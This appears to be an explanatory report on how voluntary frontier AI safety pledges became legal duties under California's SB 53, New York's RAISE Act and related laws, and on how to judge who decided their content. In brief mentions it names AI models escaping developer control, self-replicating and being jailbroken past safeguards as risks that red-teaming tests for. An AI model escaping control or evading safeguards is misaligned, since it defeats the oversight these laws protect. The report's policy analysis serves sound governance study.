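# How Voluntary AI Safety Pledges Became Legal Duties to Publish Safety Frameworks, and Who Decided Their Content

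## The path from pledge to law, and what a safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it looks for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Companies use various names for it, such as "responsible scaling policy" (Anthropic) or "preparedness framework" (OpenAI). They began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. Since 1 January 2026, a Californian statute, SB 53, has required the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. Laws with similar requirements take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE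 Act* (2026).

### Frontier models and the counting of compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is hard to put in a statute, because "most capable" changes every few months and people disagree about how to measure it. Most lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computation that goes into training as a stand-in, which a company can calculate itself.

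A model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication is an operation, and training compute is the total number of operations performed during training, like the distance a car has driven rather than its speed. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without a break, they would reach it in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

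The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI legislation, also requires the developer to add the computation from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification it applies to the model. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The law also covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

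CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, traces the 10^26 figure in the state bills to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The European Union set a lower threshold, 10^25, for its heaviest duties.

Outsiders can only estimate which models exceed the threshold. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to identify three, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and concluded that the state laws would in practice apply only to those two companies. Yet Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York. The public estimates are probably incomplete.

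Compute is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

### Why severe risks drew governments in

The concern in 2023 was that the same general ability that helps a biology student with a laboratory protocol might help someone else grow a pathogen, even if the company never intended that use. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to test their models for national security dangers, including biological and cyber risks.

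For most technologies, regulators have learned from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may not work for AI, because some of the harms could be irreversible and because AI abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, perhaps before adequate safeguards exist.

Some evidence has come in since. METR cites OpenAI's own judgement that its research tool, before the company added safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this pushed the Trump administration, which had been set on deregulation, to consider government review of models before release. The order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

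Legislators have mostly limited these laws to very large harms. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

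### The framework of an invented company

Pelican, a fictional company, is developing a general-purpose model that will use more than 10^26 operations in training. Its safety framework follows the real ones that METR compared.

The framework opens with the risk areas. Pelican picks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, meaning models that speed up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. METR found that these kinds of threats were the most common choices. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation, while Cohere's framework covers risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

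For each area, Pelican then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Biology has two. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon, and the upper one if it can help experts develop a new and more dangerous agent. Anthropic and OpenAI word theirs similarly. The thresholds depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it.

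A threshold written in words is of little use until someone turns it into a test. Pelican recruits forty volunteers with science degrees and gives them a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. All of them may use the internet, but only twenty may use the model. Pelican's rule is that the model has reached the lower threshold if the people with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without it. Nine people succeed with the model and four without it, so the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic ran trials of this general type, known as uplift trials, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

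The testers must also use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, or take other steps to bring out its full capabilities. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for inability. METR found this kind of commitment in seven of the twelve frameworks. Pelican tests its models during training, before release and afterwards, since users may find ways to get more out of a model than its makers did.

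Some mitigations, or safeguards, protect the model weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without Pelican's other protections. Others govern how people use the model. Pelican trains it to refuse, filters requests and answers, monitors accounts, and gives wider access only to vetted biologists. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal arrangement as an "if-then" pair, in which a measured level of danger requires a measured level of protection. In Pelican's version, if the model reaches the lower threshold, outside testers must fail to get a complete weapons protocol past the filters in a hundred hours of trying. This use of outside testers is called a third-party evaluation. Ideally, Pelican would also state how much overall risk it will tolerate, as a probability and a severity, and show that the pair keeps the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues gave each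 of the twelve companies less than a quarter of the available marks on that point.

Pelican's chief executive decides whether to release the model after receiving a written report from the safety team. If the filters fail the hundred-hour test, Pelican will not release the model. If the model reaches the upper threshold and Pelican cannot yet secure the weights, Pelican will also halt training. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight.

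If Pelican had written that it "may consider" a delay "as appropriate", an outsider could never show that it had broken its word. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use such phrases for significant steps like a pause in development.

Finally, Pelican promises to review the document every year and to publish each new version with its reasons for the changes. It may tighten or loosen the thresholds, for example by changing its chosen factor of two to a factor of three.

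### Four kinds of instrument

Suppose next that Pelican releases its model although the filters have failed the test. The consequences depend on where it made its promise.

If a company breaks a pledge to a government, such as those made at the White House in 2023, officials can complain and newspapers can report it, but little else can happen. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out at the time that the White House commitments were not enforceable. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) says the companies intend to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

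A company policy, such as the framework on its own, binds Pelican even less, because Pelican wrote it and may rewrite it. If Pelican violates the policy, employees may resign and customers may leave. But Pelican could also amend the policy the day before the release, and then the release would not violate it.

A code of practice is a detailed text that companies can sign to show that they comply with a more broadly worded law. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code, the AI Act, binds companies whether or not they sign. If Pelican signs the code and then ignores it, it loses its easiest way to show compliance, and the regulator can pursue it under the Act. A company that never signed must show that it complies in some other way.

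California's attorney general can go to court to seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Pelican's framework therefore has legal force, though Pelican still writes it. How much force is uncertain because, as Stelling and colleagues note, nobody yet knows what would legally count as breaking one's own framework. A court would have little basis for finding a violation if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a measure.

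### Timeline

The New York dates below come from Infobae and from National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The California dates come from the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the date of the federal bill comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) describes the first step, and CSIS and METR cover most of the later steps.

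| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven companies |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies make commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | The first company framework appears |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
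| June 2024 | The European Union enacts the AI Act |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
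| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the final, amended text of the RAISE Act |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves SB 315 |
| 23 July 2026 | Two members of the US House introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 10 November 2026 | New York opens its registration portal for large developers |
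| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 takes effect |

### Who decided?

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. They objected that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. This raises the question, for every step in the table, of whether a public authority decided what the rule demands or adopted what the companies had already chosen.

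A court will enforce an adopted rule as readily as any other, but the difference matters because whoever writes the rule judges how much danger is acceptable. In Pelican's case, that judgement is expressed in the factor of two and the hundred hours of testing, and no legislator chose either number. If the real laws work the same way throughout, the state uses its penalties to enforce the companies' own judgement, and a citizen who thinks the thresholds too loose cannot vote out the people who set them.

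Still, lawmakers who copy a practice may have examined it and found it good, and in 2023 any official would have struggled to write a sensible threshold for biological risk unaided. The origins of these policies also do not divide neatly between governments and companies. METR says it introduced the idea, and CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which many of the same experts, companies and campaigners took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. But CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to industry practice became law.

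A legislature can require a safety framework, decide who must have one, which topics it covers and what the penalties are, and still leave every threshold in it to the company, so a single verdict per law on who decided the content would be too coarse.

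## How to tell whether an authority shaped a rule or ratified a firm's choice

A law on safety frameworks has five elements, and each needs its own verdict:

- Duty: must there be a framework at all?
- Coverage: which companies must have one?
- Topics: what must the framework address?
- Substance: which thresholds and safeguards must it contain?
- Force: must the company publish it, does anyone check it, and what is the penalty for a breach?

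Each element of a rule can get one of four verdicts. The authority set the element if it imposed something companies had not adopted. It selected the element if companies' practices differed and it made one of them general. It ratified the element if it adopted what companies already did. It left the element open if it required a decision but let each company make its own. "Shaped" covers both "set" and "selected".

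These verdicts depend on who adopted a practice first, not on who thought of it. A company counts as having adopted a practice if it signed up to it or wrote it into its own policy, even if it then followed it poorly. Otherwise, a legislature could get credit for a practice that companies had already promised to follow, just because they broke the promise.

For every element, the reader compares the later text with the earliest text that contains the requirement, whoever wrote it, and marks the words that differ. Before giving a verdict, the reader also checks the drafts and amendments in between, because legislators may have added something and later removed it. Whether a law is compulsory matters only under force. Every statute is compulsory, so counting this elsewhere would make every element of every statute come out as "set".

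Legislators rarely copy a company's text word for word, so borderline cases are common. A workable test is to ask what each company would have to change, as of the day before the law takes effect, to comply. Suppose a law covers three invented companies. Pelican reviews its framework every year, Heron every two years, and Gannet whenever it chooses.

If the law requires a yearly review, Pelican changes nothing and the other two companies must adopt its schedule, so the legislature selected Pelican's practice. If the law requires a review every six months, all three must change, so the legislature set the interval. If each company only has to state how often it will review the document, the legislature left the interval open. If all three were already reviewing yearly, a law requiring yearly review ratified their existing practice.

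"Differently" refers to what a company does or discloses, so new wording that would change neither does not count. Sometimes parts of one element support different verdicts, as when publication is an old practice but the fine is new. The verdict should then follow the part that changes most for the companies, with the exception noted.

### Laws that make a firm write its own rules

The verdict will often be "left open," because a law that requires a framework leaves the company to write most of it. Regulators did this long before AI, and their reasons affect how to interpret the verdict.

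Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, started from the shortage of government inspectors. In 1968 an American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members, while the next year the federal regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. Company inspectors could also be more thorough. At one Australian drug plant Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from head office came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one person for one day a year, with advance warning. But a company may be unwilling to police itself well even when it is able to.

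Braithwaite therefore proposed that the government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before an agency approved them or sent them back as too lax. The company would employ its own inspectors, and if management overruled them, the compliance director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. The law would punish breaches of the approved rules. The agency could not approve rules below minimum standards set by the legislature. In coal mining, for example, the legislature might tell the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

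*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents this as a middle path between self-regulation and direct government command. It describes the rules as privately written and "publicly ratified", but it uses "ratified" in a different sense, because its agency examines each company's rules and can refuse them.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) covers a wider family of such schemes. A regulator can prescribe a technology when a firm acts, cap a harm such as pollution at the output stage, or require the firm to plan how it will control the harm. Coglianese and Lazer call the last approach management-based regulation.

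Their clearest example is meat processing. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing and identify the points where it could control them. The plant had to choose a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when a reading went past the limit. The regulator does not approve the plan in advance, but it can read the plan and the records and take its own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its plan looked good.

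Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well when firms differ and when regulators find the results hard to measure. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. It meets the first less clearly, because the few largest developers make rather similar products.

A legislature may reasonably leave the choice of safeguards to the company, which probably knows more about its model than any official does, so "left open" is not in itself a criticism. The public checks on that choice are what matter. In Braithwaite's scheme, an agency could reject the factor of two in Pelican's biology trial as too loose. Under the meat rules, Pelican would choose the factor itself, but inspectors could run their own trial. Under SB 53, Pelican publishes its framework and must keep to it, but does not need anyone's approval. Readers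 who object to the factor of two can only complain.

### Which evidence to trust

Drafting records, especially successive drafts of a bill, are the best evidence of whether an authority shaped a rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff summary for a July 2025 hearing, describes a version of the Californian bill that required a company's published protocol to describe its practices "in specific detail". The enacted law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each item. Legislators had therefore considered a stricter requirement before settling for a weaker one, which is not evident from the final text alone.

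Reading all the versions of SB 53 takes some care. LegiScan's log of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), lists amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, held a second hearing on 11 September because the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

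Drafts seldom show who wanted a change. A San Francisco Public Press reporter asked Senator Scott Wiener's staff who had made the individual edits to his California AI safety bill, and a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions" (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

The next step is to compare the rule with what companies had written earlier. Shared wording is strong evidence when it is long or odd and weak when it is ordinary, because two people can both write "appropriate safeguards" without having read each other. Even identical wording does not show who copied whom, or whether both copied someone else, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the drafts.

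Participants' accounts are even less reliable, because participants are trying to persuade an audience. According to Senator Wiener's office, SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". In a July 2025 press release, Encode AI (2025), one of three groups that sponsored the bill, traced the new provisions to the recommendations of the governor's expert working group. Both accounts may be true of different provisions. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener gained by making the new one look modest, and Encode gained by pointing to the governor's own experts. The legislature's finding that frameworks were already best practice calls for the same caution because, although it is in the statute, it is the legislators' account of their own work.

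The order of events is the weakest evidence. If a company's policy is older than the law, the dates show only that the legislature could have copied it.

### How the judgement goes wrong

Companies may act early because they expect a law. When the White House published the 2023 commitments, it called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so the companies that signed knew that legislation might follow. If a company writes a policy in 2024 to match what it expects legislators to demand in 2025, it will look like the originator, judging by the dates. A researcher can check for this by looking for a bill, consultation or official speech that is older than the company's text and resembles it. If there is one, it is doubtful that the authority merely ratified the company's choice. Legislators can anticipate too. After a veto, a senator may write only what he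 thinks the companies and the governor will accept, and the result will look more like his own choice than it was.

A company and a legislature may also have copied the same third source. METR says that it introduced the idea of frameworks. California's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, recommended third-party evaluations. If a company's policy and a statute both call for such evaluations, each may have taken the idea from experts like these. If most companies had already followed the advice when the legislature acted, the legislature ratified their practice. If none had, the legislature set the rule, even though the idea came from outside experts.

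The easiest mistake is to overlook provisions deleted before a law is enacted. In July 2025 the committee proposed that outside auditors check each year whether developers were complying with their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer required audits. Someone who compared only the enacted law with the companies' frameworks might conclude that legislators had never wanted them.

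When the bill came back in September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) listed the audits among the cuts that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue above which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. The deletion of the audits does not change the classification of the final text, which lets each company decide how to use outside assessors, but the classification should note that legislators first chose a stricter rule.

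### Capture

Deletions of this kind raise the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a public authority comes to serve the industry it regulates. Ayres and Braithwaite take the danger seriously because their own proposals depend on cooperation between agencies and firms, which also invites capture and corruption. They model firms as lobbying to win officials' "hearts and minds" and distinguish three forms of capture with very different effects on public welfare, some of them beneficial. Their remedy, tripartism, gives citizens' associations a real part in regulation alongside the agency and the firm.

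California had something like those three parties. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill and, according to Wiener's spokesman, gave technical help. Wiener also held discussions with TechNet, one of the three groups seeking amendments. San Francisco Public Press reports that the late changes came out of talks that included the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups and academics.

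This is decent evidence of influence and weaker evidence of capture. Wiener may have made many of the cuts because he wanted a bill that Newsom would sign. That would explain the smaller fine quite well, but it doesn't explain the loss of the audits as well, because Newsom's own working group had recommended third-party assessment. Business also did not get everything it wanted. In 2024 the state Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 1047's rule that the attorney general could see unredacted safety plans, and said it would prefer no disclosure to redactions that companies had to explain. SB 53 gives the state no power to review the redactions, but companies must still publish their plans and explain what they have blacked out.

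The four verdicts describe what an authority chose, not why, so they can't establish capture. An official may ratify a company's practice on its merits, or set a new rule because one company wanted to burden a rival. Evidence of lobbying should therefore appear beside a verdict without changing it.

### A worked example: unreleased model weights

One clause recurs from 2023 to 2025, on the protection of model weights that a company has not made public.

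| Text | Words that matter | Where the clause stands |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | A pledge of its own, commitment 3 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" | A safeguard that the company's published framework should cover |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | "in specific detail"; "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | An item in a compulsory protocol |
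| SB 53 as enacted | "approaches"; "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Item 7 in a compulsory framework |

The White House commitment was the most concrete of the four. Companies promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitment applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. It also described the weights as "core intellectual property", which companies have commercial reasons to guard anyway, so they may already have been doing much of this.

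The Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the clause twice. Its list of "current best practices" clearly copies the heading of commitment 3, almost word for word. The paragraph on what a framework should explain has a shorter version, which drops "proprietary" and the three specific measures and adds "robust". The purpose of protecting weights also changes, from protecting property to keeping severe risks below the companies' thresholds.

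California also dropped "robust". It replaced "insider threat" with "internal or external parties", which means much the same, and added "modification", so the clause covers tampering as well as theft.

SB 53's duty to publish a framework covering the security of model weights ratified a choice the companies had already made. San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. All five had agreed at Seoul to publish such a framework. How much the British and South Korean governments influenced that agreement is a separate question.

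California's legislature decided which companies its law would cover. In the White House and Seoul pledges, companies had described the models covered by their capabilities. The legislature instead used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, and no company had proposed a revenue threshold in either pledge. The immediate effect was small because all five companies had already signed, but the law will also cover future companies that never signed a pledge.

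The authority ratified the firms' choice of topics, with the possible exception of "modification", a word that appears in neither pledge. A company that restricts access to its weights to keep out thieves is probably keeping out saboteurs by the same means, so adding the word changes little about what a company must do. The word may appear in an older company policy or expert report.

California left the substance of the rule open. According to the committee's July analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and the September analysis repeats this. Under the wording of item 7 alone, Pelican could comply by honestly describing a weak lock and continuing to use it. That is less than the companies had promised the White House two years earlier. The July draft would not have required a better lock either, but it would have required Pelican to describe the weak one in detail.

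The authority set the rule's legal force, because no company had volunteered to pay a fine for breaking its own security policy. The exception is publication, which the companies had already accepted at Seoul. Publication may reveal less about how companies secure model weights than about other topics, because SB 53 lets a company redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it explains the redaction.

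Legislators also weakened the rules on weights during drafting. The July draft counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the company had to report to the state within 15 days. Legislators then limited this to access that results in death or bodily injury. If someone steals Pelican's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, Pelican does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

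## The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on AI safety. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to governments. The baseline for judging them is therefore what the companies were doing before July 2023.

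### The eight commitments

The whole text fills about three pages, and some promises are much more specific than others.

| No. | The companies promise to | Most specific demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test models, with inside and outside testers, for misuse, societal and national security risks | Attention to five listed risk areas |
| 2 | Share information about dangers with each other and with governments | Joining or founding a forum on safety standards |
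| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights | Access limits, an insider threat programme and secure storage |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes that cover AI systems |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Watermarks or provenance data, and a detection tool |
| 6 | Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | A report on each significant new public release |
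| 7 | Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | None beyond general aims |
| 8 | Use frontier AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Support for research and for education |

Commitment 1 is the closest in subject to a safety framework. It relies on red-teaming, in which people try to make a system do harmful things in order to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming covers five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of giving a model tools or control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination.

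The promises about particular models apply only to new models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The July text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the existing models that a new one had to surpass, so the promises did not require a public report on GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the explicit focus on frontier models was notable at the time. However, the text does not make clear which date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is in scope. If it means the day of release, a company that always stays slightly behind its best rival never has to test or report anything under these promises.

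The White House changed the scope for the September signatories to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a smaller company whose best model was far weaker than GPT-4 could release better models for years before any of them were covered, whereas under the September wording its next more powerful model would be covered.

The September text also adds qualifications. Companies need to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they test and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. These additions would suit companies like Salesforce and IBM, which handle other businesses' data, but the document does not list who asked for them.

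### Who wrote the text, and what companies already did

No drafts of the commitments seem to be public, leaving only participants' accounts, which are weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* calls the commitments "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", but also thanks the president for bringing the industry together to "hammer out concrete steps". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes a process "coordinated by the White House". Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, with leading the effort that produced them, though Common Sense Media had just hired him and so had a reason to overstate his role. These accounts suggest that officials ran the process and that companies had some hand in the wording, but they do not show who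 proposed any particular promise.

Companies had better access than anyone else. In May 2023 the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then requested and got a second meeting, on cybersecurity. The White House also consulted twenty governments, and Vice President Harris met civil rights, labour and consumer groups. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, told NPR that firms with a financial stake should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. The same report, Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), quotes the political economist Victor Menaldo, who thought established firms could "game" such agreements while newcomers had no say.

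Much of the content was not new to the largest companies. Two days before the announcement, Microsoft (2023) published its own commitments, beginning with a promise that it "will continue to test" its systems by red-teaming before release. The new part was that experts independent of the product team, who could still be Microsoft employees, would red-team high-risk systems. OpenAI had published a long safety report on GPT-4, called a system card, in March 2023. It touched on all five areas in commitment 1, covering weapons, cybersecurity, tool use, bias and an outside group's tests of whether the model could replicate itself.

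*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same point more broadly, noting that many established companies already hired independent testers and some published papers on the risks of their research. This is good evidence about the leading companies but weak evidence about others such as Adobe or Palantir, for which the five areas may well have been new.

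### What the commitments leave out

The commitments contain no capability thresholds, no promise to halt development or release, and no obligation to publish a framework. If Pelican had signed in 2023 and its biology trial had then shown novices succeeding twice as often with the model as without it, running the trial would have satisfied commitment 1. Commitment 6 would have required Pelican to publish its safety evaluations, but Pelican could have withheld results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. It could then have released the model immediately without breaking any of its eight commitments.

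Commitment 6 is still the nearest thing to a publication duty. Each report must cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Under commitment 1, companies will also describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. But the report comes out with a model that the company has already decided to release. A framework is useful to outsiders because they can hold the company to what it committed beforehand to do about a bad result.

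The White House wrote in its introduction to the commitments that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release. This was the administration's statement of principle, and none of the eight commitments repeats it. If the companies had accepted that duty themselves, and someone had defined "safe", they would have had to withhold products that didn't meet the definition.

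### "Substantially the same issues"

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether the issues are the same. SB 53, for example, covers the security of model weights and catastrophic risk but not watermarks. If the eight commitments can only lapse together, SB 53 has not replaced them, but if each can lapse separately, a company could argue that SB 53 has ended commitment 3.

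Under that second reading, a weaker law could release a company from a stronger but unenforceable promise, because the new law only has to cover the same issue. SB 53's clause on model weights, for example, requires less than commitment 3 did.

In 2023 the administration expected binding rules to follow soon. The July document says that managing AI's risks will require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and in September the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). He was referring to the actions the companies had just accepted, so at least in that remark the plan was for Congress to write those pledges into law.

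Observers disagreed about whether the pledges would bring legislation closer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that they could reduce the pressure for top-down control if companies kept them in good faith. Three years later, members of Congress were still introducing bills.

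### Whether companies kept their promises

Early checks relied on interviews and the companies' own answers. For the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, reports that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but that it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

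Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same summer, was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate, one of the five areas in commitment 1. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Commitment 4 is so vague that these programmes arguably still complied with it.

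Wang and colleagues made the first systematic assessment. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model. Two researchers independently scored every item, citing a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the full team settled the rest.

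The vaguer promises needed more interpretation. Only Google and Inflection passed on "empowering trust and safety teams", which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act on the commitments, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July companies' existing business better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

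Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this item as both 17% and 23% because it lists Palantir among the zero scorers in the introduction but gives it full marks in the detailed results. The sixteen scores average 16.7% with Palantir at zero and 22.9% with Palantir at 100%. At least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. The next lowest averages were 34% for rewards for outside reporting and 35% each for red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges.

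Some of the averages are misleading. The average for watermarking was 92%, mostly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The average for commitment 6 was 64%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them, but only five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two that had red-teamed for all the listed risks.

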